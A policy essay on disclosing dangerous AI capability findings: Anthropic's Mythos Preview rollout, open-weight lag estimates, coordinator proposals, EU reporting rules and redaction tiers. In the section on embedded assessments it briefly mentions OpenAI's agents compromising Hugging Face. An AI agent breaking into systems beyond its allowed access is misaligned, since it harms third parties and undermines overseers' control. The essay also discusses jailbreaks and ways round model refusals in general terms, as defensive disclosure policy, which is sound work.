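Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest trial so far of giving defenders a head start. Before the official announcement, a misconfigured website exposed a draft post about the model's risks, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* recounts. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

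Instead, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

At first Anthropic shared the finding only in confidence. On April 7 it published benchmark scores and described three sets of flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many other flaws it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that keeps the flaw secret but will let Anthropic prove later that it already knew about it.

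| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| A model of this class for the general public | 63 days, until it released Fable 5 with safeguards on June 9 |
| A version without the cyber safeguards | Still restricted, though since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access |
| Details of each unpatched flaw | Until a fix is in place |
| A full account of what partners found | Until users have widely installed the patches |

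The 63 days had no announced end date. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it launched a Mythos-class model to the public and described the new safeguards as robust enough (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, but outsiders had no way to tell.

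Defenders used the time mainly to search their own code. The first results appeared on May 22 in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

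Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of their projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still within its 90-day limit and that it was probably undercounting patches, but admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system.

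Few of the first partners were hospitals, power companies or water utilities. On June 2, 56 days after the announcement and one week before the public release, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from those industries. Giving software makers a head start also helps hospitals, but only if the hospitals install the resulting patches.

Critics doubted both the danger and the results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the data needed to check its claims. Outside tests support part of what Anthropic said. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in building attacks from flaws. Those benchmarks are weaker evidence of its ability to find flaws, which Schneier disputed.

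Later evidence gave more support to Schneier's complaint about patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed only 202 as fixed, although Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among the flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the figures come from Anthropic.

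By then, the early reports were too old for the excuse that the 90 days had barely begun. A disclosure rule that gives defenders a head start should therefore require someone to count installed protections, because the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. It should also let the people doing the repairs influence how fast the reports arrive.

### How soon another developer catches up

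A capability finding is rediscovered when another developer trains a model with the same ability. They can do this without knowing about the finding, so keeping it secret may not slow them down.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, but OpenAI already had one. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber ability in the same month as Mythos Preview. In November OpenAI introduced a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, with its own access programme for trusted defenders.

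A rival that controls access to its model adds less danger than one that publishes the weights, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a better measure of how long defenders have. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates this lag for hacking, and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates it for general ability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for one Chinese model.

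| Estimate | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, via The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | About 8 months |

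Estimates of the lag disagree partly because they use different tests. AISI put DeepSeek's model five months behind on short hacking tasks, but in a long simulated attack on a company network, the model did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. The lag also changes with each release. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

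All of these figures measure the time from one model's release to another's. An embargo starts at the finding, which may come weeks or months before release, so defenders could have a little longer than the table shows.

Sources disagree on whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 has. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, the weights came out on August 28, 143 days after Glasswing began. But Lee and Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview.

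Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April. Lambert became less sure after a large number of critical flaws surfaced in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". These discoveries do not settle the argument, because defenders using AI well would also uncover many flaws at once.

### How the best date moves: an illustration

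The numbers in this example are invented. Testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, and officials tell the main software makers in confidence. If the finding became public that day, attackers who learned from it would cause $100 million of harm. Each month the software makers remove a share *d* of the remaining danger. Each month there is also a chance *r* that another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards. If that happens before publication, the hospitals are unprepared, which adds $60 million of harm.

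After *t* months, officials should keep the secret for another month if

$100 million × d × (1 − d)^t > $60 million × r

The left side is the harm that another month of repairs would prevent, and the right side is the expected cost of leaving the hospitals unwarned for that month. With *d* at 20% and *r* at 10%, waiting costs $6 million a month. The first month of repairs would prevent $20 million in harm, the sixth $6.6 million and the seventh $5.2 million, so officials should publish after six months.

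| Danger removed each month | Rediscovery chance 5% a month | 10% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Month 10 | At once | At once |
| 10% | Month 12 | Month 5 | At once |
| 20% | Month 9 | Month 6 | Month 3 |
| 40% | Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 3 |

A higher chance of rediscovery always brings the disclosure date forward or leaves it unchanged, but faster repairs can move it either way. The date should be early if the software makers are barely making progress, because secrecy then achieves too little to justify keeping the hospitals uninformed. It should also be early if they are very quick, because they soon finish the work that secrecy was protecting. An official considering an extension should therefore ask how much repair work was done last month, and refuse if there was very little.

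Open-weight models tend to arrive after a fairly predictable lag, so a constant monthly chance is unrealistic. If the chance is instead zero for three months and 25% a month after that, with repairs at 20%, the best date is month three. The 90-day default used in software may be a reasonable starting point for hacking findings too, because it ends shortly before the shortest of the 2026 lag estimates. Officials should be able to end the embargo early if a testing institute finds that a new open-weight model has nearly the same ability.

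### Announcing a capability without explaining it

In the example, publication is a single event, but a developer can announce that a capability exists months before explaining how the model got it, or never explain. The objection is that even the announcement helps imitators. They learn that the goal is reachable, so they can spend money on it with less fear of failure, and they may also learn where to look.

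The students who replicated GPT-2 had much more than an announcement to work from, since OpenAI had held back only part of its work, so their success is weak evidence that an announcement alone helps others reproduce a capability. Glasswing is a closer test. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and released it four months after Anthropic had shown what such a model could do, so Anthropic's success may have encouraged Z.ai. On the other hand, GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as the Glasswing announcement, too soon for OpenAI to have started it in response. Anthropic also attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer was already trying to improve.

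The announcement clearly helped defenders. Anthropic says it prompted many organisations outside the project to check their own code with models that anyone could buy. A hospital's managers are unlikely to pay for urgent security work if they have never heard of the threat.

A bare announcement gives away more when the finding is surprising. People already expected models to get better at hacking, so rivals who heard that one had done so learned mostly about timing. If a model succeeded by a route that specialists had thought impossible, the fact that it worked could be the most valuable part of the secret. Shevlane and Dafoe make the related point that defenders gain little from a warning about a misuse that is already obvious.

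For an expected capability such as hacking, the public notice should come early and name the general field, the threshold and what defenders should do. It should leave out the training method, the testers' tools and any specific target. For a surprising capability, even the bare notice should stay confidential until an official outside the company decides whether the public needs it. Officials should have a short version ready from the first day of the embargo in case of a leak, which Anthropic experienced before its own launch.

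## Deciding who receives which version

A civilian government coordinator should hear of a dangerous capability finding first, in a short notice that leaves out how the testers got the result. Government testers and specialist agencies should hear next, then the companies and institutions that can reduce the danger, and finally the public. Each should get only the detail it needs to act, because any recipient can leak the finding and some can misuse it. Telling a government first also carries risk, since governments run hacking operations and sometimes lose secrets.

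### The 2024 proposal for a coordinator

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* sets out the most detailed plan for routing findings. Joe O'Brien and colleagues wrote it after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability can serve both attack and defence. Under the plan, a finding goes through four steps.

1. Finding. A developer, a hired evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher sees evidence of a dangerous capability.
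2. Reporting. The finder tells a single coordinator, preferably inside the US government. Developers must report by law, and anyone else may.
3. Triage. The coordinator's staff judge what kind of danger it is and how urgent, then send the report to the agency that leads on that danger. A cyber finding would go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the gravest cases to the National Security Council.
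4. Defence. The lead agency calls together a working group of other agencies, companies and researchers, who verify the finding and prepare for it.

The plan gives defenders time only if attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. In the proposal's hypothetical cyber example, a developer reports partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it. The example is optimistic, because it assumes that a year is long enough and that operators install the fixes.

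O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million. At the top of that range, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year. Volume can grow faster than staff, as it did at CERT/CC, the long-established coordinator for software flaws. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, analysed 434,000 of CERT/CC's emails and found that it coordinated 5.8% of the flaws in the US national database in 2012, but only 0.2% in 2019. It became more selective as the database grew, and gave priority to flaws that affected many vendors. An AI coordinator should set its priorities in advance in case its reports also outgrow its staff.

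The proposal names four US government bodies that could host the coordinator. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already received such reports. CISA has links to companies that run critical infrastructure, and the Department of Energy has laboratories that can run classified tests. The US AI Safety Institute had technical expertise and belonged to a non-regulatory agency, so companies might speak to it more freely. Companies told the researchers they feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. They were also unsure whether sharing results with one another would break competition law.

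### What exists in December 2026

Congress has not created a central coordinator for these findings, and no other body fills that role. Developers' duty to report some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked. The AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, tests models, but developers don't have to send it their findings. The EU's AI Office and the state offices that receive confidential risk summaries exist mainly to oversee developers rather than to warn hospitals or software makers.

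Companies have filled part of the gap themselves. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic acted as its own coordinator but brought in few hospitals or utilities at first, and a public coordinator could have asked for them to be included sooner.

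### Whether a government can keep the secret

China is the clearest example of how a reporting duty can help a state's hackers. Since September 1, 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rule also restricts publication before a fix exists and bars people from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry's reports reach bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security, a spy agency that conducts hacking operations abroad. A year earlier, Microsoft had noted that Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason.

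This evidence suggests that spies can see the reports, but it is circumstantial, because neither Microsoft nor the Atlantic Council tied a particular attack to a particular report. The pressure on companies is easier to document. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is very widely used software, to its maintainers before telling the ministry.

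Democratic governments have also kept software flaws for their own use and then lost control of them. The US National Security Agency built an attack tool that exploited a Windows flaw it had not reported to Microsoft. The tool leaked in 2017, and within weeks criminals had used it in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

A notice that a model can break into networks is less useful to a spy agency than details of a software flaw, because the agency would still need the model. The greater risk comes afterwards, when officials test the model, learn how to draw out its full ability and perhaps ask to keep using it. The law should therefore limit recipients to testing, warning and defence, and require a record of who opened each report. That limit will be hard to enforce where one organisation both attacks and defends. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example,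 is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A civilian body such as CAISI is a safer first recipient, and it can consult the intelligence agencies when it needs their expertise.

A coordinator outside government would avoid some of these problems. CERT/CC belongs to a university and keeps the contents of its emails confidential, which helps it win companies' trust. But it cannot compel anyone to report and has no authority over the agencies that would have to respond. The Frontier Model Forum has expertise, but its members are the companies the rule is meant to bind.

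### The EU's attempt at safeguards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to tell governments about unpatched flaws, but with more protection against misuse. The duty began on September 11, 2026, and covers products with digital elements, from software to connected devices. Makers must report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. They file a single report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The report normally goes to ENISA and one national response team at the same time, and that team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

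ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a company must provide about an exploited flaw at each stage.

| Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | The company, the product, a title, the type of event, and the countries where the product is on sale, if known |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the company has done, and what users can do |
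| 14 days after a fix is available | A full description, the severity and impact, details of the fix, and the attacker if known |

If a company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027 that criminals are exploiting a flaw, it must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a patch on March 22, the final report is due 14 days later, on April 5. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the 14 days start with the fix, so without a fix the final report never falls due. An AI rule that copied this deadline would never require a final report on a capability that nobody can patch. The act's rule for severe incidents is a better model because it requires a final report one month after the 72-hour notice, whether or not the company has solved the problem.

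Security experts objected in October 2023, while the law was still a draft, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The digital rights group EFF, which signed it, counted 56 experts. They warned that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unpatched flaws, which governments could use for surveillance and thieves would want to steal. A skilled attacker could reconstruct a flaw from knowing that it existed. They also expected software makers to become less receptive to researchers if every report led to a series of government notices. They asked for a ban on offensive use of the flaws and for companies to report only after a fix was public.

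The European Union (2024) kept the 24-hour deadline in the act it adopted but addressed some of the other objections. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration does not trigger the duty. The first warning can leave out the technical description. Notifying the authorities does not by itself increase a company's liability.

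The first national team can also hold a report back from the others. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this only if the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits and the usual restrictions on handling would not be enough. The team must also have a specific reason, such as:

- The company expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
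- The report contains enough for someone to build an attack.
- A partial report is enough for other countries to protect themselves.

It can also bypass a national team that has suffered a breach or seems unable to keep the report confidential. In rarer cases, ENISA itself receives only an outline of the 72-hour notice. But the European Commission did not include the ban on offensive use that the experts had asked for.

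There is little experience to judge by so far. The first version of the platform is in English only, cannot connect to companies' own software, and does not yet take voluntary reports. Markovic notes that a company that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. Ireland's team accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. ENISA's first trends report may not appear until September 2028, so outsiders could wait almost two years for official evidence on whether the notices help.

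An AI coordinator could copy the staged form, the protection from liability and the power to bypass an insecure recipient. But it should share findings more cautiously than the EU does, because a capability finding may still be unknown outside the developer, whereas at least one attacker already knows about an exploited flaw by the time a company reports it.

### Sorting the content into tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological test report into three tiers, which can be used to decide what each group sees.

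| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the general field, who took part, scores on public benchmarks, the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, techniques that raised the model's score |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and, "when appropriate", government agencies | A specific way to exploit a specific model, training data, private test sets |

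In the hypothetical hospital evaluation, the public would learn that volunteers with little training had used the model to attack practice networks, and roughly how well they did. The tools and settings that raised the score from seven networks to nine would be in Tier 2. A trick that made the released model stop refusing would be in Tier 3.

The Forum marks 8 of its 18 categories of information as ones that can belong in different tiers depending on the result. A developer would normally publish the names of the models it tested. But if one was unusually good at producing harmful information and had weak safeguards, the developer should restrict its name, because misusers would then know which model to try. A summary of the findings is also normally public, unless it confirms a specific new biological threat. The Forum also suggests sharing the details of a vulnerability more widely once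 the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

The Forum would still name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. This makes sense for a service that the developer can correct, but it is harder to defend for a model with downloadable weights, which nobody can withdraw.

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had drawn out a model's abilities, but too few agreed to put this in Tier 1. The compromise is to publish the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, and share the techniques only with trusted readers. Some experts also argued that developers should disclose more when they claim a model *lacks* a dangerous ability than when they claim it has one. That seems right, because outsiders need the details to check whether the testers tried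 hard enough, and an account of failed attempts usually helps misusers less.

The tiers are a useful guide to content, but they set no deadlines and let each company decide when it is "appropriate" to tell the government. A mandatory rule should give that decision to the coordinator. It should also use one standard form for public reports, because if a company always names its models and then omits a name, attentive readers will infer that something is wrong.

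### Telling other developers

Different developers' models often share weaknesses, so a jailbreak found on one company's model may work on its rivals' models, but the person who finds it usually has to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

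In 2025, Longpre and other researchers called for shared infrastructure to distribute these reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how disclosure centres could use tags to distribute them. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to all those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. FLARE-AI is a working version of the idea. A researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required fields, and chooses which developers, databases and coordinators receive it. By default, the system keeps no central copy, because a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be a target for theft.

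Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI for reporting flaws in deployed systems, not for reports that the law requires. It would suit a report of a jailbreak that exposes a dangerous ability in several models, because each developer can fix its own safeguards. A test result from an unreleased model is more sensitive. Automatic subscriptions would send it to everyone who had picked the matching tag, so the coordinator should approve each recipient.

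Rivals would also like to know what a competitor's next model can do, so the coordinator should give them only the test and the threshold, without the exact score or release date. The law should state that sharing this much for safety does not break competition rules, which would remove one of the worries O'Brien and colleagues recorded.

### Telling defenders, and the case of Meltdown and Spectre

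In June 2017 a Google Project Zero researcher warned Intel, AMD and Arm of flaws in their processors, later known as Meltdown and Spectre, that could let one program read another's secrets. Chip makers could not fix them alone, because operating systems and cloud services also had to change, so more and more companies learned about the flaws in confidence over the following seven months. They planned to publish the details on January 9, 2018.

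The secret came out early because programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusual change. News reports then forced the companies to publish on January 3, before some suppliers were ready. When many people work on a defence, their work can reveal the secret even if nobody breaks the embargo.

The group was large but left out some important defenders. Intel had not told the US government's cyber response team before the news broke, although the Wall Street Journal reported that it had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. CERT/CC was not involved in the preparations either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, but soon revised that advice. Smaller cloud providers had to start work at the same time as attackers.

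A simple calculation shows why the omissions were a poor bargain. Suppose that each recipient has a chance *q* of leaking the secret during the embargo, independently of the others. With *n* recipients,

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The table uses an invented *q* of 1%.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Added by one more recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 28 | 25% | 0.8 points |
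| 50 | 39% | 0.6 points |

A CERT/CC case includes about eight email addresses on average, according to Sridhar and colleagues, although the largest had 1,222. Notifying all 27 EU national teams plus ENISA would make 28 recipients. The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients, which is a good reason to start with only a few. But once 50 organisations know, leaving out a national response team lowers the risk by only 0.6 points and may deprive that country of time to prepare. Real recipients also differ, and a hospital with poor security may be far more likely to leak than a large software company.

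More recipients also mean more work. In the first year of a CERT/CC case, each additional vendor was associated with about 20% more email. If that rate held, five more vendors would mean about two and a half times as much email. A coordinator should therefore notify defenders in two waves, starting with the few companies that can protect many others at once, such as makers of operating systems and hospital software. It could then reach operators through groups that already share security warnings within an industry, such as the Health ISAC for healthcare.

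China's 48-hour rule complicates the first wave. A company covered by the rule may have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw in its product within two days of hearing about it from a coordinator. The rule covers flaws in products, so a general warning that a model is good at hacking would probably not trigger it. The coordinator can send that warning early and withhold details of specific flaws until the company is ready to fix them.

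### Recipients, content and deadlines

The coordinator should also share findings with friendly governments that accept the same limits on use, since they may have their own testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and the same model may threaten their citizens. For legislators, regular counts of findings by field and severity are enough, without the names of unreleased models. The public version is released last, and the developer must justify anything it removes.

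Anyone who learns of a finding early could also profit by trading shares, as company insiders have done before investors were notified. The rule should ban every recipient, including officials and defenders, from trading on a confidential finding.

The 72-hour, 30-day and 90-day deadlines in the matrix below are based on evidence from securities filings and software embargoes. The deadlines in between are estimates, and lawmakers should revise them after the first few cases. If anyone can already download the model, the coordinator should warn defenders within days.

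| Recipient | Content | Deadline | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government coordinator | A one-page provisional notice with the model, the field, the evidence in outline and who has access | 72 hours after the first credible evidence | Theft, or use for spying |
| Regulators responsible for the developer | The same notice, forwarded by the coordinator | 1 business day after the notice | Leaks from offices with weak security |
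| Specialist agencies | The kind of attack, who is exposed and how soon other models may catch up | 2 business days after the notice | Offensive use |
| Government testing institute | Results with and without safeguards, the settings that raised the score, and access to the model | 7 days after the notice, with a follow-up report by day 30 | Leaks of ways around the safeguards |
| Makers of products at risk | The kind of attack, and any flaws found in their own products | As soon as the coordinator confirms that they can act | Visible repair work, or onward reporting to another state |
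| Other frontier developers | The test and the threshold, plus full details of any jailbreak that works on their models | At once for a shared jailbreak, otherwise day 30 | Commercial use |
| Friendly governments | The specialist agencies' version | When they accept the limits on use | Offensive use |
| Operators, such as hospitals | Defensive steps and the time available | When the first protections are ready, or by day 60 | Leaks, because there are so many of them |
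| Legislators | Counts and trends | Every three months | Leaks for political advantage |
| The public | A short warning if the capability is an expected one, then the redacted report | The warning when the coordinator clears it, and the report at release or on day 90, whichever is first, unless an official grants an extension | Misusers can read it |

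## Writing redaction rules and checking them

A developer should remove a line from its public report only if the line would give someone planning harm more help than public sources already do or, within narrow limits, if it would show competitors how the developer built the model. If readers need the removed line to judge the conclusion, the developer should replace it with a safe summary. Readers cannot see what is missing, so a rule also needs ways to catch a developer that hides too much, none of which is reliable alone. A regulator can hold the full text, an outside reviewer can say whether the gaps mislead, and a published hash of that text can later prove what the developer knew.

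### A test for each line

Whoever prepares the public version should ask whether each item adds uplift beyond public sources, and whether an overseer who has only the public version could judge the conclusion without that item.

| | Overseer needs it | Overseer can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds uplift | Summarise it in public and give the full text to named recipients | Remove it |
| Adds no uplift | Publish it | Publish it, unless it is a commercial secret |

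The developer could test whether a line adds uplift by giving one group of volunteers a search engine and another group the search engine plus the line, but asking two specialists separately is quicker. If either thinks the line adds uplift, it stays out until an official decides. The specialists should then read the whole public version, because lines that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, attackers may be able to work out which product has the flaw from a report that mentions one hospital product in its methods and an emergency patch in its timeline.

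Suppose the developer in the hypothetical hospital evaluation is preparing its report for publication on May 30, 2027. The table's wording and new details are invented.

| Item | Adds uplift? | Needed to judge the conclusion? | Text of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | No | Yes | "People with one computing course try to break into hospital networks." |
| Score | No | Yes | "Volunteers entered 2 of 20 networks without the model, 3 with the release version, and 7 and then 9 with a version that did not refuse. Our threshold was 10." |
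| Prompts | Yes | Partly | "Testers spent 300 hours improving their requests." |
| Transcripts | Yes | Partly | "Two outside experts read the transcripts of the nine successes. In seven, they thought the model had done most of the work." |
| Safeguard weakness | Yes | Yes | "Testers found one way round the refusals. We fixed it on April 20 and will describe it on August 28." |
| Conclusion | No | Yes | "We cannot rule out that the model gives novices material help, and we are treating it as if it had passed the threshold." |

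The developer should publish all four scores, because the 3 alone would mislead readers. The results for each practice network belong in the restricted version, since they would show attackers which defences failed.

Transcripts are the hardest item to replace, because without them readers cannot tell whether the volunteers or the model did the work and have to rely on the experts' count. An overseer whose decision depends on that count should see the restricted version.

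The developer fixed the safeguard weakness in April but waits until August to describe it, because other developers' models may have the same one. If the weakness were still unfixed on May 30, even admitting that it existed might prompt misusers to look for it. The developer could then leave out the sentence admitting it, but should also have to leave out any claim that its safeguards are adequate, because no redaction should make the remaining text more reassuring than the full text.

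### Two precedents from biology

In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers describing altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

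*Science* said its response would depend on the government producing a plan to give the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them, but no such system existed. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody could set up controlled access quickly. In March, the board read revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months.

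The first recommendation may still have been right when it was made, because by March the board had clearer manuscripts and new evidence that the details could help scientists watch for dangerous strains. But the dispute shows that a redaction is hard to sustain without a working way to get the full text to people who need it. The redaction also came late, because Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September 2011. The 12 to 6 vote shows that well-informed people can disagree when they apply the same test to the same text, so a rule has to name who decides.

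In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) studied the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins in ways the software did not reliably catch. The Microsoft-led team kept the details confidential while the software's makers updated it.

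*Science* then published the paper without the most sensitive data and methods. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds this material in tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want it must say who they are and what they need it for, and sign an agreement on its use. It made sense to keep controlling access after the embargo ended because the updates did not catch every redesigned protein, so the details could still have helped someone trying to misuse them.

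The researchers in this case wanted to withhold the details and helped arrange controlled access to them. A developer under a mandatory rule may want to withhold far more, or may not want to pay for a system that lets outsiders read what it withholds. The government should therefore choose the organisation that controls access, and developers should fund it.

### Which grounds a rule should allow

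Laws and proposals accept different reasons for redaction. *Embedded assessments* are reviews in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to hosting them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the redactions Amodei would allow in the evaluators' reports and recommends similar limits.

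| Ground | State laws, for developers' reports | EU Code, for the public summary | Amodei's proposal, for evaluators' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information | Commercially sensitive information |
| Security | The developer's cybersecurity | Details that would weaken safeguards | Security-sensitive information |
| Danger to others | Public safety and national security | Not listed separately | Not listed separately |
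| Legal duties | Compliance with other laws | Not listed | Legally privileged material and other parties' confidential information |
| The finding is unfavourable | Not listed, but no express ban | Not listed, but no express ban | Expressly barred |

The express ban in the last row is worth copying. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company could argue that an embarrassing test score meets both conditions.

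A ban on redacting for bad motives is hard to enforce because the developer can nearly always offer another reason. An overseer could ask whether the developer would have published the same item if the result had been reassuring. If a developer published its virology score in three reports while the score was low, then called it commercially sensitive in the fourth when it was high, it should have to explain what changed.

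Charnock and colleagues would also let the developer correct factual errors within a time limit, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether any redaction is material to the conclusions. They discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings, so that the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to volunteer, but a mandatory rule should not include it because companies would have to take part anyway.

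Actual agreements have been looser than these proposals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw partway through without outsiders knowing. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had compromised Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

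In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. In November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic under terms that still let the company redact anything non-public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, so Anthropic arguably kept Amodei's promise, but that promise did not cover the evidence behind the conclusions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. A law based on that principle should specify whether evaluators may publish their evidence as well as their conclusions.

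### The argument over commercial secrets

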